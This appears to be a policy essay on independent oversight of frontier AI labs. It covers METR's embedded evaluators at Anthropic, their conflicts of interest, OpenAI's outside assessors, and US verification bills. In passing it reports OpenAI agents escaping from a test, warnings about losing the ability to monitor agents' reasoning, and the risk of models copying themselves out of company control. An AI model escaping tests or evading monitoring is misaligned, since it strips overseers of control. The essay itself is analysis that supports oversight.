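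Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators whether or not other labs did. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow.

In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, explains that this was difficult to resolve because the information a company most wants to protect may also be the best evidence of how dangerous its model is.

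METR published its own proposals on October 14, calling for private interviews with a lab's staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

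Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details if there is a strong enough reason. The team also must not share what it learns with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

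METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then comment publicly on the redactions, including whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Without this right, a lab could remove a damaging passage and leave readers thinking they had seen everything important.

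Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where it reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

These terms clearly improve on some earlier ones. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the test, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top.

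It is less clear who can end the arrangement. Press accounts of the October terms give no end date and mention no limit on Anthropic's right to withdraw access. In September, Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* described an eight-week agreement. No law requires Anthropic to host METR, so the company could presumably let the arrangement lapse, though doing so just after a critical report would look bad.

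Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Another is the size of the team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still preferred the arrangement to none.

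### Follow the money

Two days after Amodei's essay, Bass (2026), a Substack author, claimed on X that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". His evidence was indirect. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had invested in Anthropic and put the shares into a foundation, Good Ventures. According to Bass, Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of a network of organisations that includes METR's backers. He concluded that METR could not risk harming Anthropic.

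Part of this is documented. Protos cites Forbes reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, and that the donated stake was at most 0.8 per cent of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, such a stake would be worth up to about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz confirmed that all the shares were in "our foundation" and that he got no personal benefit from them.

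The link between those shares and METR is less certain. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing does not name Anthropic, because it reports private investments only in broad categories. Good Ventures is the founding partner of a separate grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which Bass also counts among METR's backers. Coefficient's chief executive said the shares had not gone to his organisation. Protos did not verify Bass's claims.

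The claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll contradicts METR's stated policy of taking no money from the AI companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, and its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, as well as organisations connected with effective altruism. The most important question is how much of its income comes from donors who hold shares in Anthropic, and describing Good Ventures as the main funder of a whole network does not answer it.

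Bass's theory is also hard to test, because it would fit either a reassuring or an alarming METR report about Anthropic. A reassuring report would protect the shares, and an alarming one would add to the fear that, according to Bass, creates hype for Anthropic's models.

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it relies on a donor whose wealth rises with the value of a lab it assesses, even if the donor never mentions the lab. METR could largely settle how serious this conflict is by publishing how much each donor gives and whether that donor owns shares in a lab METR assesses.

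The labs also give METR access to their models and large amounts of free computing credit for its tests. This isn't income, but METR could not do much of its work without it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence, both financial and operational, among the things an evaluator needs. METR has a better claim to financial independence than to operational independence.

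### Friends, offices and jobs

The evidence of personal ties is stronger, because much of it comes from METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Several METR employees used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

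Gyges credits METR for this candour but thinks the problem is worse than the disclosure suggests. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would generally have to stay away from its audit. Gyges argues that METR, by that standard, would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

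None of this shows that a friendship has changed one of METR's findings. But the rules for accountants do not require such proof. They exclude certain relationships in advance because outsiders could rarely tell whether one had affected a particular judgement. The stronger defence of METR, and of CAISI, is the practical one that many of the people who know how to test frontier models have friends or former colleagues inside the labs.

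A more specific example appeared in December. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reported, based on METR's disclosures, that one evaluator on METR's November report about Anthropic had been discussing a job with the company. The November report includes a checklist written by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. METR answered no to the checklist's question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or its direct competitors.

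That answer was accurate, but the question is too narrow. Bak-Coleman points out that it doesn't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. Scientific journals usually ask for more. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the four years before an author submits a paper. METR did disclose the job talks. Disclosure lets readers discount a judgement, but it doesn't stop the evaluator from wanting the job.

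David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture a year earlier, also criticised METR's ties to the labs in September 2026. He and Gyges had very different aims. Gyges wanted a stronger check on Anthropic, while Sacks had complained about state regulation of AI companies.

Anthropic responds that METR reaches its own conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said METR had "complete independence" in preparing the November report. METR says its reports on the embedded work will describe the limits on its scope and access. Neither response addresses friendships or future jobs, but readers can partly check both responses against what METR publishes.

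### The FTC inquiry

On September 30, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, disclosed an inquiry into the AI industry. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026) reports that a senior official told Reuters the inquiry included METR as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The known facts do not support an accusation against METR, though its inclusion could easily sound like one.

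On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* repeats an Axios report that other organisations would receive subpoenas later. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesman said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them.

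None of these reports describes a demand to METR or says the FTC suspects it of anything. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack, so the FTC would have an ordinary reason to want its records.

### A review that disagreed with Anthropic

METR's published work gives some evidence of how it treats a lab it knows well. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

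Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were badly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown that people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument dealt mainly with full automation. A model might speed up AI research a great deal, and so increase the danger, long before it could do all the work.

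METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

METR published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It recommended that people read the original review and promised another if the final changes affected its opinion. Anthropic apparently accepted at least some of the criticism, although METR's expectation does not prove that the company made every change.

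The review is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public. It is weaker evidence of what METR would do if more were at stake, because both organisations agreed that the model was safe enough and Anthropic did not have to withdraw or delay anything.

### The November report

METR's next major report on Anthropic was a harder test of the evaluator's independence. METR worked with the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and published its findings on November 5, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and said this estimate was also very uncertain.

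Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got 1.9 on Anthropic's own index because its access let it include models the company had not released. Anthropic employees also claimed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

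The finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the report, writing in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Yet investors might welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before, so the report doesn't show whether METR would publish something plainly bad for Anthropic's business.

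Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. By contrast, METR had reported that, apart from a few cases it noted, the redactions in its four-company pilot hid nothing important to its conclusions.

McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said the project had begun before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, so the report does not show how Anthropic will use its narrower right to redact under the October terms.

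The redactions make METR's perceived neutrality more important because sceptical readers can't check its reasoning against evidence the lab has removed. They have to decide whether to trust METR, so it matters a good deal who its friends and donors are.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

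Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang wrote that their former colleagues would now fear raising concerns or working closely with outsiders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts by Korbak and Wang.

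OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to a statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it had also found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. The company said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

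The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said OpenAI dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Both sides therefore agree that contact with outsiders was part of the dispute, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not described the information, so outsiders can't judge its account.

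Whoever is right, other employees have reason to be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A lab can reduce this fear by stating clearly what its staff may share, as Anthropic did in its October terms. METR's proposal for private interviews would also help, because managers would not know who said what.

### OpenAI's four assessors

The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on November 16 it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains that METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

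The terms fall short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at the company, but OpenAI will choose which employees the team can speak to. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation cannot be truly independent if the company controls so much of it.

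Apollo did get some protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements do not give them employee-level access.

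Goodfire's position shows how difficult it is to find assessors without ties to AI labs. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire will now work inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The evaluators' own guidelines would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not prevent the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and OpenAI evidently did not think the investment disqualified Goodfire.

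OpenAI chose METR two months after critics had publicised METR's ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's biggest competitor. If OpenAI believed that METR favoured Anthropic, it had good reason to choose another evaluator. Perhaps it did not believe this, or perhaps it valued METR's expertise enough to take the risk. OpenAI also needed outside assessors to keep a promise it had made under a White House accord, and few organisations could do the work.

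### How much an audit can establish

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest may see too little to support a firm conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on what the company says.

- At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. They recommend this as a minimum for frontier AI generally.
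- At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. They recommend this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- The third and fourth levels demand still more checking of what the company says. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result. Neither level is feasible yet.

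The paper came out in January 2026, before the embedded arrangements. METR's access at Anthropic seems closest to the second level, since its team can look at internal practices and talk to staff. But the team cannot routinely see the models' architecture, and it works with systems and records that Anthropic controls. It might well discover an honest mistake or a risk the company had overlooked, though it would have much more trouble discovering a determined attempt to mislead it.

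Brundage and colleagues have a stake in the matter, since three of them work for METR and others work for Apollo and Transluce, all of which could benefit from more demand for audits. Still, the paper's scale makes it harder for any auditor, including METR, to claim more than its access can support.

### Who should pay the evaluators

On September 18, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be another embedded evaluator. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay directly for the evaluation work. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source existed yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

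Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If it assessed Claude harshly, it could lose a client and raise doubts about a tool its own business depends on. But an important customer may find it easier than a small nonprofit to insist on answers.

Every source of money brings its own conflict.

| Who pays | Example | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | METR | Donors may own shares in a lab or hold strong views about AI, and can stop giving |
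| The company under assessment | Accenture at Anthropic | The evaluator may lose the work if it displeases its client |
| All the labs, through a common fund | None yet | The labs share an interest in cheap and lenient tests, and may control the fund |
| Government | CAISI, though it does not embed staff in the labs | Officials may want particular results or stop publication |

A common fund would be the best way to stop one lab from punishing a critical evaluator, provided that the labs had to contribute and did not choose who assessed them. If a lab could withdraw its money or pick its evaluator, the fund would do little more than pass on the lab's payment. Government money could work similarly if a law protected the evaluator's right to publish. Donations avoid direct payment by the labs, but they may not last, and it would be risky for permanent oversight to depend on a few rich people.

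Brundage and colleagues see an urgent need to explore new ways of paying auditors. They also propose safeguards that would help no matter who pays. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would prevent a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People moving between labs and auditors, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. A cooling-off rule would have made it much harder for a METR evaluator to discuss a job at Anthropic while assessing the company. Neither donations nor a government grant would have prevented that conflict.

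## Licensing private bodies to check the labs

METR and Accenture assess Anthropic on terms they agreed with the company, and no public official had to approve either. In 2025 and 2026 several legislatures considered a different arrangement, in which the government would license private bodies to check AI developers and could revoke those licences. Recent bills call such a body an independent verification organisation, or IVO. A licence could give an assessor some authority even with people who doubt its neutrality, because an official would have examined its methods and its ties to the labs. But in most versions of the plan, the developer still chooses and pays the assessor.

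### Regulatory markets and private governance

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed one form of the idea, which she calls "regulatory markets". The government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which write the detailed rules and compete for business. The government holds the regulators to account for the results. The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, explains the reasoning. Legislators understand frontier AI less well than the labs do, and any rules they write soon go out of date. Private regulators would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to keep improving their standards.

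*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes optional oversight. A developer that opts in must satisfy a government-authorised private body that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, it gets protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but would have trouble suing the developer. The protection might not cover an accident that no customer caused, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test.

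Ball wants the government to authorise several bodies, so that they can try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would oversee a whole company, including its research practices and internal models, because developers now update models almost weekly and a rule tied to one model soon becomes outdated. A private body could also pass safety information between rival labs, which might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. Ball acknowledges that the bodies might compete by being lenient, and his proposal includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom".

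Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned his proposal into a model bill and has promoted it to state and federal lawmakers. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and accepts no donations from corporations, including frontier labs. As with METR, this does not rule out donors who own stakes in the labs.

Connecticut adopted a version of the plan in the spring of 2026. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years, and their certification will help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

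### How California's bill lost its liability shield

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, was at first very similar to Ball's plan. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. The legislature later removed most of what developers would have gained from the bill.

| Version | Who approves the private bodies | What a developer gains from their approval |
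|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | Immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a certified model |
| May 2025 | The Attorney General | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which the victim can rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special protection in court |
| September 2026, as signed | The Government Operations Agency | An audit that a court treats as relevant but not conclusive |

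The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original immunity, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the presumption that replaced it. Immunity would end a victim's case, while a presumption would let it go ahead but make the victim prove that the developer had been careless. Under the signed law, the victim faces no special obstacle, though the developer can still show the court a favourable audit.

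The early drafts also gave the private bodies more power. According to the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a body could certify a model and later withdraw the certificate. To qualify, the body had to submit a plan for dealing with specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves out of a company's control. The signed law has no such list. Only the bill's liability shield failed, although AI Frontiers says the bill itself did.

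The bill gained support as it became weaker. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Assembly approved the final version 67 to 6 on August 30, 2026, and the Senate agreed to it with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, together with a companion bill, AB 1405.

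### What California's two laws do

SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an IVO. Under the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of any company it assesses. An IVO may not depend on a company it assesses for its operations or management.

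The law still allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but not from hiring somebody else the next year after a bad one.

An IVO that owns shares in a developer or does other business with it can still qualify under the law, but the agency has to judge whether the relationship affects the IVO's decisions. If Accenture applied, for example, its fee from Anthropic would probably be acceptable, but the agency would have to decide whether to accept the two companies' much larger joint investment. A designated IVO must report every year on any changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

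The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The list doesn't include harm caused by a system the IVO had approved. The agency might treat such harm as a sign of incompetence, but the law barely reflects Hadfield's central idea that private regulators answer for outcomes.

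The law also involves the labs in the standards. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from AI companies "that are competitors". Legislators apparently hoped that rivals would notice if one company tried to shape a rule in its own favour. This is a sensible precaution against favouritism between labs, but it protects less well against rules that suit all of them.

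AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers AI auditors more broadly and creates a state registry for them, as the journalist Ramos reported when Newsom signed it. An auditor may therefore have to register under AB 1405 and also seek IVO status under SB 813. An earlier text of AB 1405 also barred auditors from having conflicts of interest and from disclosing information without authorisation, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. The 2025 version let the public report an auditor's misconduct. The agency estimated that running that version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025)).

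SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. In a statement on the signing, McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and says it carries out a recommendation of the governor's expert panel (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). But with the liability shield gone, developers have little reason to hire one. Demand may instead come from Illinois, which will require audits from 2028. A designated IVO could advertise its status to companies that need an auditor there.

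### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would apply to frontier model developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two separate examinations of these companies. A yearly compliance audit would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. A licensed IVO would then judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. The Illinois law requires a compliance audit but not the second examination.

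For the IVO, "good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition gives the verifier a lot of discretion. The verifier would have to estimate both, and a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could argue for accepting a great deal of risk.

The checking would work as follows:

1. The IVO gets access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems, and reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time.
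2. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems.
3. The IVO has another seven days to say whether those steps are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the department a summary with the IVO's opinion and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

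A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. The June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, had given that job to the director of CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would appoint the new official, so the change would do little to protect licensing decisions from the political pressure that CAISI has faced. The bill's independence conditions concern independence from the AI industry, not from the White House.

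Those conditions go further than California's. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, whereas California considers independence from the company being assessed. It would also have to disclose its funding sources and check its own staff for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules. For compliance auditors, the bill itself forbids any financial interest between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the result.

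An IVO would lose its licence if it misled the government about its plan, lost its independence, let its methods become obsolete, or verified models that turned out not to be safe enough. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so it has good reason to put its doubts in writing.

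However, the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost $1 billion in property could not sue it. Some protection is probably necessary, since few nonprofits would verify a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But this protection makes the threat of losing the licence much more important.

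### Supporters and opponents

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Fathom welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. King, a fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called it the most promising bill so far because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now praised the sponsors for listening to civil society, in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces.

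Much of the opposition to the June draft concerned its effect on state regulation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and would give the labs more power (Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*). The introduced bill would still stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. By November, Trahan was reconsidering the limit on states.

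OpenAI and Anthropic accepted weaker forms of outside checks in their own federal proposals. Anthropic's leaked draft bill had the same payment rule as SB 813, so on outside checks it differed from the FRONTIER Act mainly over whether a public official should decide who is fit to assess a lab.

### Why a developer might prefer a lenient verifier

According to the AI Frontiers essay, all these schemes share a flaw in that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that demands expensive changes may lose its client to one that doesn't. This can happen even if nobody takes a bribe and every verifier believes in its own methods, because the developer only has to pick the verifier that honestly recommends the least expensive changes.

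Suppose, for example, that a developer can choose between two licensed verifiers that charge the same fee, and that an accident would do $10 billion of harm to other people. The developer expects to pay a quarter of that, because some victims could not prove their case and the developer could not afford the full amount.

| Cost per year, in millions of dollars | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
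|---|---|---|
| Fee | 2 | 2 |
| Changes and delays that the verifier requires | 5 | 40 |
| Expected harm to others (chance of an accident × $10 billion) | 100 (1%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Share of that harm the developer expects to pay | 25 | 5 |
| **Total cost to the developer** | **32** | **47** |
| **Total cost to everyone** | **107** | **62** |

The strict verifier saves society $45 million a year, but the developer saves $15 million by choosing the lenient one. A liability shield gives the developer even more reason to choose the lenient verifier. If either certificate gave full immunity, as it would have under the first draft of SB 813, the lenient verifier would cost the developer $7 million and the strict one $42 million.

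If the government assigned one of the two verifiers at random instead of letting the developer choose, expected harm would fall from $100 million to an average of $60 million. More importantly, a verifier could no longer win business by being lenient. The result would still depend on which verifiers were licensed. With nine lenient verifiers and one strict one, expected harm would be $92 million, so developers would have a strong interest in who got a licence.

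If every lab paid into a common fund and the fund paid the verifiers, the $2 million fee would drop out of both columns, but the lenient verifier would still be $15 million cheaper. The fund would change the outcome only if it also chose the verifier.

Making the government liable for bad licences would put pressure on the official who grants them. Suppose the state had to pay victims another quarter of the harm. Licensing the lenient verifier would then cost the state an expected $25 million a year for this developer, compared with $5 million for the strict one. An agency that had to pay this from its own budget would have good reason not to license the lenient verifier. If taxpayers covered the bill without the agency noticing, the rule would compensate victims but wouldn't improve licensing decisions.

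AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to find out how dangerous a model is. Insurance would also make more money available for victims, which raises the share of the harm that the developer has to worry about. In the example, the strict verifier becomes the cheaper choice once that share passes about 44 per cent. At 60 per cent, the strict verifier would cost the developer $54 million, against $67 million for the lenient one. Insurance is weakest for the largest disasters, because the losses could exceed what any insurer can pay and insurers have no past losses on which to base a price.

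### The credit rating agencies

Banks have already used a system in which companies choose and pay the bodies that assess them. Before 2008, a bank that packaged mortgages into securities paid a credit rating agency to rate their safety. The bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the one that gave the most favourable. Regulators used ratings to restrict what banks and investment funds could hold, so the bank needed a good rating whether or not buyers trusted the agency. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

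Payment was only one cause. The agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated the chance of house prices falling across the whole country at once. Companies paid for the ratings of their ordinary bonds too, and those ratings held up much better. One difference was that a few large banks arranged most of the mortgage securities, so an agency that offended one of them could lose a lot of business. Verifiers of frontier AI would be in a similar or worse position, since only a handful of developers would have to hire them.

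Congress considered random assignment after the crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law required a study instead, and the companies that issue securities still generally choose who rates them. Even a reform that seems simple may be hard to pass when every company in the market prefers to choose who evaluates it.

Supporters of licensed verification reasonably reply that regulators did little to check the agencies' work before 2008. Fathom argues that the FRONTIER Act would hold developers and verifiers to one public standard, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". The Under Secretary could also order a fresh assessment at any time to see whether another verifier reached the same result.

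The threat of losing its licence would deter a verifier from leniency more if the government checked its work more often. Suppose the licence is worth $20 million in future profit. If the verifier would lose it only after an accident, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, leniency has an expected cost of $200,000 a year, far less than the $2 million fee it would lose if a stricter review drove the client away. If government checks had a one in five chance of exposing the leniency, the expected loss would be $4 million, more than the fee. But the department would then need enough skilled people to repeat some of the verifiers' work, and a shortage of such people in government was one reason for using private verifiers.

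In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose putting that expertise in a single board that would write audit methods and keep them up to date, as similar bodies do in accounting. They argue that a growing number of inconsistent audit standards does active harm. With one board, auditors could compete on price and skill without competing to offer the easiest test. The FRONTIER Act would centralize standards only in part, since the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for every assessment but each verifier would still propose its own benchmarks. Ball would object that a single board might settle on the wrong method and leave nobody free to try a better one.

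## The labs' plan for their own standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a joint standards body. It would write safety rules for frontier AI and certify the auditors who check compliance. The FRONTIER Act would put a government official in charge of that work. In July 2026 the companies planned for the body to have federal oversight, but by late September they were going ahead without that oversight.

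### How the plan lost its government supervisor

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the United States set up a body to test the most capable models before companies release them. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent technical staff and enough computing power for large tests. In August he stepped down from running Google's AI work. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he remains DeepMind's chair and plans to spend more time on policy.

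OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

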